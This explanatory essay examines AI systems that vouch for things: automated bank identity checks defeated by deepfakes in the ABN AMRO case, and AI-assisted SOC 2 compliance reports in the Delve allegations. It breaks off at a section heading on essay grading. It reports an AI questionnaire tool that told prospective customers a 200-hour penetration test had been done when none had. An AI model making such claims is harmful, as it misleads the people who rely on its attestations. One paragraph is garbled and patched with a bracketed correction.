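# When an AI system vouches for others: identity checks, certificates, code approval and the grading of other models

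## What does it mean for an AI system to vouch for something?

An attestation is a statement that something meets a stated condition, made for others to act on. Notaries attest to signatures, auditors to company accounts, and senior programmers to changes in shared code. AI systems now make such statements too, about whether a person is who they claim to be, whether a firm meets a security standard, whether code may go into a product, and whether another AI model behaves safely. People and other software then act on these statements without repeating the check.

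Suppose a woman wants to open an account with an online bank. She photographs her passport and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces and reports a match. The bank opens the account. Weeks later she applies for a flat, and the landlord accepts the bank account as proof of her identity.

The software here is the attester, the person or system that makes the attestation. The applicant is the subject; in other settings the subject may be a firm, a code change or a model. The claim is that the person holding the phone is the person the passport describes. The bank is a relying party, meaning it acts on the attestation without comparing the faces again. When the landlord relies on the bank, the bank becomes an attester too. A trust chain is a series of attestations in which each relies on the one before. The landlord at the end of this chain has seen neither the passport nor the selfie,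 and probably does not know that software compared them.

Standards bodies build such chains on purpose. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, divides an identity check into three steps. The checker collects documents and details that single out one real person (resolution), confirms that the documents are authentic and the details accurate (validation), and confirms that the documents belong to the applicant (verification). NIST accepts documents from banks as "fair" evidence, the weakest of its three grades, because banks must verify their customers and the next checker can reasonably expect that they did. It also requires these documents to have security features and details that can be checked against a credible source. A landlord who glances at a bank statement assumes the bank verified its customer but skips the other checks, so he may repeat the bank's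 mistake if it misidentified the customer.

### What gives a human attestation its value

British passport rules are unusually explicit about what vouching requires. For some paper applications, including those for a first adult passport, another person must sign to confirm the applicant's identity and certify the photograph. Under the government's guidance, *Countersigning passport applications and photos*, the signer must have known the applicant for at least two years, and not only professionally. Relatives, partners and housemates may not sign. The signer must be of good standing in the community or belong to a recognized profession, for example as an accountant, barrister or dentist. Signers also put their own passport number on the form, and HM Passport Office may contact them.

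These rules ensure that the person vouching has evidence (two years of acquaintance), can recognize someone familiar, is independent of the subject, and has something to lose. A dentist is presumably no better than a plumber at recognizing a neighbor, so the list of professions makes more sense as a list of people with a reputation at stake.

An AI system has these qualities to different degrees. It can have access to more evidence than the neighbor, since software can check a document number against official records in seconds, but it is limited to the inputs it is given. The face-matching software has only two images and whatever data the bank has connected to it.

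Competence is the quality AI systems can best claim to have, and the easiest to measure. How much measurement is enough depends on the stakes. In *Assurance of AI Systems*, the dependability researchers Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reserve the word "assurance" for a justified claim that failures will stay under some bound, such as one in a million uses. They argue that general improvements in reliability do not establish such a claim, and that testing alone cannot support it for anything beyond everyday risks. Engineers normally supplement testing with an understanding of the system's internal design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for machine learning, where behavior emerges from training examples and the inner workings are opaque. A bank that can tolerate an occasional wrong account may be able to get enough confidence from testing. Where mistakes must be extremely rare,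 Bloomfield and Rushby advise putting simpler, better understood systems around the AI component and trusting the component itself as little as possible.

Software has no personal ties to the applicants it checks, but it may not be independent, because the people who build, buy and tune it have their own interests. For example, a bank that wants new customers chooses the vendor and settings for its identity checks. The problem is more obvious when a language model grades its own output.

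Having something to lose is the hardest quality to find in a machine. In *AI assertion* (2025), the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn argue that only an entity open to sanction can make an assertion. As Williams and Bayne explain in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), sanction in this sense requires that listeners track a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can track a chatbot's credibility, and that training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to it. To show why this is not enough, they imagine a thermometer with a feedback button that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The complaints change its behavior, but nobody would say they had punished it, because it has no interests to damage. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think present chatbots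 have interests either. If a bad verdict leads to a lost contract, the vendor bears that loss, not the system.

### Vouching as evidence and vouching as taking responsibility

How much that absence matters depends on what vouching is, which philosophers of testimony disagree about. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, uses the name evidentialism for the view that a statement supports belief because it is evidence that what it states is true. In the simplest version, the listener has found that statements like this from sources like this are usually right, and infers that this one probably is too. Richard Moran defends a rival account, the assurance view, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes open responsibility for its truth, and that this act makes the statement a reason to believe, of a different kind from ordinary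 evidence.

Peter Graham illustrates the contrast in his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*. Someone who sees a friend walk to the fridge for another beer has evidence that there is beer in it. If the friend tells them there is beer, she also gives them a right to complain if there is none.

On the evidence account, a verdict from software can be good evidence in the way a thermometer reading is, and the relying party needs to know how often the system is wrong on similar cases. The assurance account is much harder for machines to satisfy. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines cannot bear responsibility and so cannot stand behind their words. On their view, a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for the machine. They suggest that people rarely notice this gap because a designer,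 manufacturer or regulator has usually done so already.

Sparrow and Flenady borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, a parrot that reliably squawks "that is red" at red things. The parrot works as a measuring instrument. Someone who has watched it for long enough may rely on it and tell others what color a thing is, but that person is then responsible for the claim and cannot shift the blame to the parrot. Sparrow and Flenady do not require the person vouching for a machine's output to explain its inner workings in every case. A record of reliable output may be enough, if the person who observed it has a record of sound judgment.

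Their verdict on outputs that nobody has vouched for seems too harsh. Brandom, as they report, accepts that a listener can infer the presence of something red from the squawk, because the two tend to occur together. A low error rate is useful regardless of who stands behind the output, while responsibility without reliability is a rather poor guide to the truth. Schmitt points out that even for Moran an assurance supplies only some reason to believe, and how good a reason depends on background conditions such as the speaker's sincerity and care. He contrasts this with a promise, which binds the person who made it even if they made it carelessly, whereas a careless assurance gives the listener no good reason to believe anything. So a relying party has grounds to ask for both an error rate and the name of someone who will answer for the errors.

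The landlord's position is more awkward, because nobody addressed the face-matching verdict to him. Some defenders of assurance hold that only the person addressed receives the special reason to believe. Moran, on Graham's reading, thinks that an overhearer receives it too. Only the addressee may complain, but anyone who knows that the speaker faces a complaint has reason to expect the speaker to be careful. Graham compares this to speed limits, since only the police enforce them, yet every driver can count on most other drivers to respect them. That reasoning applies to an AI attester only if someone faces a penalty for a wrong match, and who that is in law is a separate question.

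Whoever deployed an AI system may be the one responsible when it vouches for something. This would fit what philosophers call proxy assertion, in which one party speaks and another is responsible for what is said. Williams and Bayne retell a story in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop to ask for flour on his behalf. They doubt that chatbots fit this pattern, because proxy speech ordinarily has a clear principal behind it. Systems that vouch may fit it better than chatbots do. A bank that uses software to check customers' identities, for example, chose the software, set its limits and put its own name on the account.

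People do not always wait to find out whether there is a principal. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), an essay on AI testimony, argues that *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026)|

[Correction: the paragraph above broke off in a malformed source marker. It should read as follows.]

People do not always check whether there is a principal before they rely on what an AI system says. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), an essay on AI testimony, argues that users in ordinary conversation treat AI output much as they treat testimony. They argue with chatbots and cite them, and developers build the systems to apologize and correct themselves. The essay concedes that its evidence is partly introspective. If people treat formal verdicts the same way, relying parties may take them as assurances that nobody has given.

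### A valid signature on a false statement

Digital systems often attach a cryptographic signature to an attestation. The issuer keeps a secret key and uses it to compute the signature from the exact text of the statement. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, the statement came from a holder of the secret key, and nobody has altered it since.

Verifying a digital credential does not imply that its claims are true, according to *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for digital licenses, diplomas and similar documents. The standard separates verification, which establishes that a credential is authentic and current, from validation, in which the relying party applies its own rules about which issuers to believe on which subjects. In one of its examples, a university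 issues a credential stating that Pat is a graduate. If the registrar's records are wrong, the signature still passes verification, as does the bank's signature on a statement about a customer whose face the software matched in error.

Computer engineers also use the term "attestation" in a narrower sense, for a device signing claims about its own hardware and software, and this practice has the same limit. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, explains that a software hash, a short fingerprint of a program, is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit of the code.

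Nor does a signature show that a person read what it covers. Software can hold the key.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

The same signed approval can therefore rest on very different amounts of human judgment.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What the human does | In a bank's identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Gives an opinion on each case | Examines each case and signs | A clerk compares the faces with a match score on screen |
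| Screener | Sorts the cases | Examines flagged cases and signs for all | A clerk opens the flagged files and approves the rest in bulk |
| Signer within limits | Issues attestations in cases that meet set conditions | Decides the other cases | Software approves clear matches and sends doubtful ones to a clerk |
| Only attester | Issues every attestation | Nothing before the verdict takes effect | Software accepts or refuses every applicant |

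Escalation is when the AI attester passes a case to a human. A countersignature is a human approval added to a verdict that the AI system has already reached. Screening and signing within limits are more similar than they seem, because in both, no human examines the easy cases. A clerk who approves those cases in bulk adds no evidence, but does add the name of someone responsible, which has some value on the assurance account.

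NIST makes a coarser distinction, between attended checks and unattended ones, which run without a human agent. It permits unattended checks at the lower two of its three assurance levels. At the highest level, a trained agent must deal directly with the applicant in an on-site session. NIST also describes "trusted referees", people with extra training who handle applicants the standard process cannot accommodate, for example because a recent name change has left their documents inconsistent.

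### False acceptance, false rejection and the threshold

An attester can make two kinds of error: false acceptance, which is approving a subject that does not meet the condition, and false rejection, which is refusing one that does. Counting either kind requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer as established by a better method than the one being tested.

Suppose the bank's software gives each pair of images a similarity score from 0 to 100, and the bank accepts everyone at or above a threshold. Eight honest applicants score 95, 92, 90, 88, 84, 79, 73 and 66. Four impostors score 81, 70, 58 and 41.

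| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| 75 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| 85 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

No threshold classifies every applicant correctly, because the most convincing impostor scores higher than three of the honest applicants. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more honest applicants, and lowering it accepts more of both. To reduce both errors at once, the bank needs scores that separate the two groups more clearly, through better software, clearer images or additional evidence.

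The landlord cannot tell from these rates alone how likely a given account holder is to be an impostor, because that also depends on what share of applicants are impostors. At a threshold of 75, one of the seven accepted applicants is an impostor. If the error rates stayed the same but only one applicant in a thousand were an impostor, about one in 3,000 accepted applicants would be.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does and who bears it. In large AI data centers, a false rejection can be the more expensive error. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. A bank weighs its fraud losses against the customers it turns away, but it doesn't count the losses of the landlord who relies on the result.

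## How does software vouch for a person's identity, and what follows from one wrong check?

Banks and other financial firms must by law check their customers' identities and the risks they pose. These checks are usually called "know your customer" (KYC). DNB, the Dutch central bank, calls banks gatekeepers and expects them to know who their customers are, where the money comes from and what customers intend to do with an account. A passport and a selfie mainly help establish who the customer is. Many banks now let software handle that part through a phone app, often without any employee seeing the application.

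### From photograph to decision

The check starts when the applicant photographs a passport or identity card. The software finds the edges of the document, straightens the image and reads the name, date of birth and document number. Passports also carry lines of machine-readable text with check digits, which the software recalculates to catch misread characters. The bank now knows what is printed on the document, but not whether it belongs to the applicant, because a copy of somebody else's passport contains the same text.

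Next the software tests whether the document is authentic. It compares the layout, typefaces and visible security features with a template for that type of document, and looks for signs of editing. Some apps also read the chip in a modern passport, which holds the personal details and photograph, digitally signed by the issuing state. The chip is much better evidence than a picture of the printed page, since any change to the data would invalidate the signature. But a stolen passport correctly passes this step, because the document is genuine.

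The face match is meant to link the document to the applicant. The software converts each face into a list of numbers, measures how similar the two lists are and reports a match if the score clears a threshold. A match means that the two images resemble each other about as closely as two pictures of one person normally do, but it does not show that both images are genuine.

The liveness check looks for evidence that a real person is in front of the camera now. It may ask the applicant to turn their head, or it may only analyze the footage. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a commentary from a company that sells fraud-awareness training, describes the face match as a test of consistency and the liveness check as a test of presence. Any living stranger can pass a liveness check, and a doctored picture can pass a face match, so the bank needs to establish that the live face and the matching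 face are the same.

Watchlist screening then compares the applicant's name and date of birth with lists of people under sanctions, and usually with lists of public officials whose accounts need closer attention. A clear result means only that the name on the document resembles no name on the lists, so this step depends entirely on the earlier ones. If an impostor has got this far with a stolen passport, the software screens the victim, who is probably on no list. The file then gains a reassuring result that provides no evidence about the person holding the phone.

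Finally, a set of rules or a statistical model combines the results and accepts the applicant, refuses them or passes the case to a human. These checks can all be correct and still not prevent misuse, because someone can open an account in their own name and then hand the bank card to a criminal. Partly for this reason, Dutch banks must keep monitoring customers after accepting them and report unusual transactions to the national financial intelligence unit.

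### The ABN AMRO accounts

In 2025 a man used real identity documents and altered images of his own face to open dozens of accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* reports from a court hearing that the bank asked applicants for photo ID and a selfie, and that face recognition software compared the two. Some of the documents came from social media. Others belonged to people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent the supposed landlord a copy of their ID.

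The fraud ran for months and came to light because one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face. ABN AMRO then investigated and found the other accounts. DutchNews.nl does not identify who or what spotted the mismatch. iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness checks, credits the bank's team, and Brightside credits a human reviewer who looked at an application the software had passed. That is plausible, though both companies are commenting from outside the bank and have something to sell. If they are right, a person caught the mismatch just by looking at the two pictures. But dozens of earlier applications, presumably with better pictures, had raised no alarm.

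Criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which callers pose as bank staff and persuade people to move their money. Prosecutors also linked cash deposits to money laundering, according to iProov. The wrong matches harmed both the people whose names were on the accounts and the people whose money went into them, though neither group had any part in the check.

At the hearing the man denied knowing about any deepfakes (AI-generated images, video or audio that imitate real people). He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had produced the images while controlling his computer remotely. Investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone.

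Published accounts of the case give different dates because the Amsterdam court ruled later than expected. It had planned to give judgment on March 31, 2026, but ordered further investigation that month and sentenced him on June 17. He received 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to a report by the broadcaster NOS excerpted in Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). That report gives the number of accounts as 47, while the March coverage gave 46. He must also pay the bank just over €13,000, as Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports, more than twice the €6,240 that prosecutors requested in March. The payment comes to less than €300 per account and compensates only the bank.

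Nobody has published how many applications the man made in total, so we can't calculate how often the checks failed in his case. We can for a similar case in Hong Kong, where iProov reports that police arrested eight people in April 2025 over a ring that had used 21 stolen identity cards in 44 account applications. Roughly 30 of these succeeded, or about two in three. That rate is alarming, but it describes one ring that came to public attention because it had been successful, so it can't be taken as the share of all forged applications that get through.

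### Official findings on deepfakes

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to make financial firms identify customers from reliable and independent sources. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, published in 2025 after a discussion among officials and experts, warns that deepfakes can defeat these checks. It says the risk is growing because firms rely more on facial recognition and video, many of their systems cannot detect synthetic images, and criminals can exploit weak rules in one country to enter the international financial system. One jurisdiction described "hybrid" identities, which mix details of a victim and a suspect, as an emerging way to open bank accounts. The paper offers cases and expert opinion but no estimate of how often this happens.

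FATF concludes from its cases that human expertise still matters because people notice anomalies that automated systems miss. The ABN AMRO mismatch fits that conclusion, but in another case in the same paper, software caught the problem. A bank had asked a company with suspicious transactions for photographs of its premises, and the bank's image-analysis system found that the background strongly resembled one in a counterfeit document from an earlier customer. A clerk would probably not have remembered one shopfront among thousands. People seem to be better at recognizing when a picture makes no sense, while software is better at matching it to earlier ones.

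Some of the most useful warning signs appear only after an account opens. FATF lists several customers using the same device, rapid payments into new accounts and withdrawals that immediately follow deposits. One man running 47 accounts might well produce such patterns, but a check that considers each application separately cannot detect them.

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) covers 17 programs that swap one face for another and eight that replace a device's camera feed with other footage, all discussed online between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the face-swapping programs worked in real time, and only three of those could feed their output into a live identity check. Most of the camera tools seemed unable to defeat modern checks reliably.

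The World Economic Forum's findings on face-swapping programs are rather weaker evidence than they sound. The Forum acknowledges that it drew them from the programs' own documentation and websites, with no direct testing. It also did not validate the tools against every commercial identity check. Yet it concludes that its evaluation has shown that even moderate-quality fakes can deceive certain systems under some conditions. The Amsterdam and Hong Kong cases support that claim better than a survey of product descriptions does. The sample is also more than a year and a half old, and the Forum expected the remaining technical barriers to fall soon.

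Figures on the growth of attacks come mostly from companies that sell defenses. iProov, for example, reports that camera-replacing attacks on Apple's mobile devices rose by 1,151% in a year. Without the starting number, readers can't tell whether attacks rose from ten or from ten thousand. Brightside, which also has a product to promote, sensibly advises treating such figures as showing only the direction of the trend.

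### What a required error rate covers

NIST's guidelines cover people who use US government information systems, so they did not bind ABN AMRO, but they are a useful reference because they set numerical limits on error. One limit applies to a biometric system's false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly reports as a match. While drafting the current version, NIST tightened that limit from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

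A false match rate of one in 10,000 is strong protection against an ordinary impostor. Someone who presented strangers' passports with unaltered photographs of his own face would need around 470,000 attempts to open 47 accounts by chance. The man in Amsterdam submitted images altered to match, and the false match rate does not measure how software performs on those. A bank could meet the standard on every ordinary comparison and still repeatedly approve such applications.

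The guidelines therefore need a separate requirement for fakes. According to iProov and Brightside, the final 2025 version makes detecting "injection" a control objective at higher assurance levels. Injection means feeding prepared images or video into the check in place of the camera's live picture. A control objective requires the bank to have a defense, but a relying party would also want to know how many fakes get past it. iProov argues that vendors' claims about that number mean little without independent, accredited testing. Even then, a test covers only the fakes that existed when the laboratory ran it.

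iProov goes further and asserts that advanced liveness detection would have caught the ABN AMRO selfies. This may be true, but public reporting does not establish how the images reached the bank or exactly which defenses it had in place. What the case does establish is that the bank's checks as a whole failed dozens of times against one determined person.

A bank might try to catch repeat applicants by comparing each new selfie with those of all its existing customers. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, a search through a million customers would produce about 100 false matches for every honest applicant. The bank could require a much closer match before flagging an applicant, but it would then miss more repeat applicants. Searching every customer's face to find a few criminals would also intrude on customers' privacy.

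### Honest applicants who fail

Each additional step can cause the software to reject more honest applicants. Suppose the checks for document capture, document authenticity, face match and liveness each wrongly stop 2% of honest applicants, and that these errors are unrelated. Then nearly 8% of honest applicants fail at least one step. In practice some errors will coincide, since a poor camera can spoil both the document photograph and the selfie, so the total would be somewhat lower. A bank with a million applicants would still have to check tens of thousands of honest people by other means.

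Stricter checks for fakes can make this worse. The World Economic Forum lists flicker, uneven lighting and delayed responses among the signs of a manipulated video, and notes that low bandwidth and weak devices exaggerate these signs in fakes. An honest applicant with an old phone and a bad connection may show some of the same signs. The Forum recommends that vendors tune their systems for dim rooms and slow connections to reduce false alarms. The software is likely to wrongly flag people who can't afford a good phone more often than others.

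Average error rates can also hide differences between demographic groups. If a system wrongly refuses 1% of applicants from a group that makes up 90% of the total, and 3% of everyone else, its overall rate of wrongful refusal is 1.2%. That average looks acceptable, but members of the smaller group are three times as likely to be wrongly refused.

The best-known measurements of how face recognition errors differ between groups are from 2019, when the US standards agency evaluated a large number of algorithms. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs, they tended to be highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. The rates at which algorithms failed to recognize the same person usually differed by less than a factor of three. The higher false match rates made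 people in the affected groups easier to impersonate, at least by someone who resembled them, and they had no way of knowing it. Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2019, so these figures are a poor guide to current performance, but they are a reason to demand current results for each group.

A refused applicant usually knows about the refusal and can try again, use a different document or ask to deal with a person, but may not be told the reason. The World Economic Forum recommends that identity checks give short, readable reasons for suspecting a fake, partly so that human reviewers can handle appeals faster. It also recommends that financial institutions maintain an appeal procedure. In the European Union, data protection law generally entitles people to human intervention when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means.

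Formal complaints are a less certain route. In January 2026 a customer who wanted ABN AMRO to remove his personal data from one of its anti-money-laundering lists lost his case before Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services. The bank said it had listed him because he had not supplied the information and documents it requested, so it could not complete its checks. The dispute was about missing paperwork and did not involve a face match, but it shows that an unfinished check can leave a record. A person whom the software wrongly failed would have reason to settle the matter before the bank's file showed only that he had not completed his identification.

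A person whose identity an impostor has used is worse off than either. They never applied, so nobody sends them a refusal, and they may learn about the account only when a debt collector or the police contact them.

### From one accepted identity to many accounts

Once a bank has accepted a customer, it rarely repeats the full check. NIST's guidelines distinguish identity proofing, which establishes who someone is at the start, from authentication, which confirms on later visits that it is the same person. An impostor who passes the first check can pass all the later ones, because the phone, password and card linked to the account are his own.

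Facial login can make the original mistake worse for the victim. When ABN AMRO introduced phone sign-up, registered customers could also confirm their identity in the app with a selfie, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. If a bank compares later selfies with the one from the original application, the victim might fail to match because the bank has stored the impostor's altered face under the victim's name.

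The sign-up procedure from that time also relied partly on other banks' checks. Besides a selfie and a photograph of an identity document, ABN AMRO asked new customers for a one-cent payment through iDEAL, a Dutch system for paying directly from a bank account, so applicants needed access to an account at another bank. This extra evidence was easy to obtain, but its value depended on how well the other bank had checked its customer, because an account opened with a false identity could help to open the next one. Coverage of the 2025 fraud does not mention such a payment.

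Digital credentials are designed for this kind of reuse. Usually, an issuer such as a government office or a bank checks a person and gives them a signed digital statement of what it found. The holder keeps this credential in a digital identity wallet, typically a phone app. When a verifier such as a landlord or another bank needs proof, the holder presents the credential, and the verifier's software checks the issuer's signature and that the credential belongs to that wallet. An EU law adopted in 2024 requires every member state to offer its residents such a wallet. The NIST guidelines also cover federation, a related arrangement in which a service accepts a login from another organization instead of running its own.

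There is a strong case for relying on one careful check. With a passport chip and perhaps a trained official, it may well be more reliable than a dozen hurried selfies. Wallets can also reduce the supply of stolen documents. The people who answered the Amsterdam advert sent copies of their ID, and anyone who has a copy can try to use it. A well-designed wallet could have proved their identity to the supposed landlord without giving him anything he could use to impersonate them elsewhere. It could also have disclosed less, for example by confirming that an applicant is over 18 without revealing a date of birth.

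The same restraint removes a chance to catch mistakes. Anyone who saw both pictures in the last ABN AMRO application could have noticed that the document showed a woman and the selfie a man. A verifier that receives only a signed statement that the customer is a particular woman sees neither picture. If the verifier is a bank, it may still be legally responsible for its own customer checks, but it lacks the evidence that would have made it suspicious. The signature is valid and the wallet belongs to the person presenting it, so every new verifier will get the same result until the issuer discovers the error and withdraws the credential.

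## What is a certificate worth when software prepared or graded it?

A company that stores its customers' data with an outside software firm can't inspect the firm's security itself, so it asks for a report from someone who has. For the same reason, a university asks an applicant from abroad for an English test score. Software now helps prepare many of these reports and grades many of these tests.

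### Who does what in a SOC 2 report

In the United States, business customers usually ask software firms for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. It describes a firm's controls, meaning the rules and safeguards that protect data, and gives an accountant's opinion on them. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, oversees the standards. A report can cover one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two firms' reports may cover quite different things.

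A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, and it is supposed to give as much assurance as an audit of financial statements. State law requires a licensed accountant to do the work. Some vendors sell "SOC certification", but AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki says in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that there is no such thing.

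The firm being audited describes its own systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. It also lists its controls, often with a consultant's help, and supplies evidence such as screenshots, logs and training records. The auditor decides how to test each control, runs the tests, records the results and signs the opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The firm then gives the report to its customers, who are the relying parties.

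Dozens of vendors sell platforms that automate part of this work. The platforms can connect to a firm's systems and collect evidence that clients used to send as screenshots, according to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy. This may well produce better evidence, since software can check the settings on every laptop while an auditor might look at ten. But most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign the opinion, so some refer their clients to a network of accountants who can. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, complained in the article that any five reports from the template-driven vendors were the same apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes for this business, so the complaint needed checking, which became possible a month later when an anonymous critic published hundreds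 of leaked draft reports from one vendor, Delve.

### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023 and promised to use AI to get companies through these examinations in days. The startup soon reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous employee of a former customer, writing as DeepDelver, accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of faking compliance for hundreds of customers. The employee had investigated with people at other customers, and their main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' draft reports.

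The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of them, and a sentence with a grammatical error ("an organization-wide Information Security Policies") appeared in 492. DeepDelver also alleges that the drafts already contained the parts that only an auditor may write.

| Part of the report | Who should provide it | What Delve's drafts contained, according to DeepDelver |
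|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The auditor | A finished conclusion and the license number of one audit firm |
| Statement of accuracy | The company | Standard text for the company to sign |
| System description | The company | Standard text, with space for a few paragraphs and two diagrams |
| Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls; the auditor designs the tests and records the results | Standard controls, tests and results |

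Some drafts already contained the test results and the auditor's verdict before the customer had filled in its description or signed anything.

The shared sentences are weaker evidence than they seem. In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026), Clarence Chio, who runs a company that sells vendor-risk software, describes the 493 reports as nearly identical. A search for one sentence can't establish that the reports are nearly identical, and firms with similar safeguards could reasonably describe them in the same words.

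The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test how the firm announced significant changes in key staff, because there had been none. Even if 95% of firms had no such change during the period, which seems generous for startups, the chance that all 259 had none would be less than two in a million. Every report also listed cyber insurance as a control, but stated that it could not be tested because no cyber incidents had occurred. An auditor could have tested it by asking to see the policy.

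### Delve's answer and what has come out since

Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that customers may choose their own auditor, and that similar wording is normal when firms adopt standard controls. It also said that the ready-made board minutes and policies, which DeepDelver calls fake evidence, are templates for customers to edit.

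Delve agrees that it supplied a draft report, and in its own account the draft comes before the auditor's tests. It does not address the claim that drafts already contained the results of those tests. The leaked files are drafts, so they don't show what the auditors did next. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed what they received, but an auditor might have thrown out the ready-made results and done the work properly.

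In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He did not admit fraud, but said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, offering customers free repeat audits, and halting all automation that touched the auditors' work. Such substantial changes suggest that the process was unsound, though a company might also make them to calm its customers.

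Kaushik also claimed that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses and stolen the spreadsheet. In December 2025 he had told customers that human error made the document public. Both accounts could be true if someone went looking for the document and found it unprotected. A hostile source is a reason to check carefully how the evidence was selected, but it does not explain why 259 test results were identical. Delve also says the data came from its own files, which makes it difficult to argue that the spreadsheet is a forgery.

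Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed Delve, had cut ties with the company by early April. In late May, Chio still described the allegations as unproven. The shared text is well documented, but the claims that Delve fabricated evidence and that auditors signed without testing remain allegations.

Two of Delve's customers suffered security incidents that spring. *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that hackers planted malware in the open-source code of one, LiteLLM, which then dropped Delve and sought a new certification. Hackers used an app from the other, Context AI, to get into the systems of the cloud company Vercel. Neither incident shows that a better audit would have prevented it. Companies with thorough audits get hacked too, and a SOC 2 report covers only particular controls during a particular period.

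### Which failures were automation's?

DeepDelver describes the product as having almost no AI beyond a chatbot and a tool that answers security questionnaires. Delve disputes this and says it has more than 120 automated integrations. Either way, a template is enough to copy a conclusion into hundreds of documents. If the allegations are true, automation made it easy to produce a report that looked finished, and the auditors failed to do the one job that software could not legally do for them. An accountant who received a draft with the results already filled in could have refused to sign it.

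The questionnaire tool is a clearer case of software making false statements on its own. Large customers often send suppliers a list of security questions. DeepDelver's employer had adopted Delve's standard policies unchanged, although it knew they described safeguards it did not have. The tool treated those policies as fact, so its answers to prospective customers stated that the firm had commissioned a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt by specialists to break into a system) when it had only run an automated scan. DeepDelver admits that the employer noticed and kept quiet, so people share the blame for that error.

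The tool answered about 70% of the questions, which Kaushik cites as evidence that Delve's AI works. The figure doesn't measure how many of those answers were true, which a buyer would want to know.

Price was another warning sign. DeepDelver says that Delve cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding a second certification and the penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid $30 an hour.

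### What the AICPA has said

The AICPA's guidance addresses the same conduct without naming Delve. Pawlicki said in April 2026 that the biggest problem in the market was vendors who allegedly promised favorable opinions and drafted boilerplate reports for accountants to sign without doing any work. She considers such a report worthless. She also said most SOC reports are done properly and most accounting firms use these tools appropriately, though she gave no figures. The AICPA has an interest in defending a service its members sell.

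AICPA's ethics guidance concentrates on the contracts between auditors and platforms. Its *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) warns that these arrangements can seriously threaten compliance with the profession's code of conduct. According to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, a platform may, for example, supply most of an auditor's clients, set the audit fee or deadline, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence. An auditor in that position has a good reason not to disappoint the platform, even if nobody asks for a favorable result. If safeguards can't remove a significant threat to independence, the auditor must turn down the work.

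The AICPA has also changed its instructions for peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's work. Checking a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A reviewer who finds unreasonable timelines or other warning signs may pull several files, often about five, and compare them. If a firm's reports, sample sizes and tests are identical because it has not designed its examinations around each client's risks, the work does not meet professional standards. From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work.

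Five files are a tiny sample from a firm that signs thousands of reports a year, but they should be enough to expose a template. A template would be harder to detect if a language model worded each report differently, because reviewers would have to notice that the tests and sample sizes were the same. Peer review also can't reach people who sign as accountants without a license, which is a matter for state authorities.

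### How software learns to grade an essay

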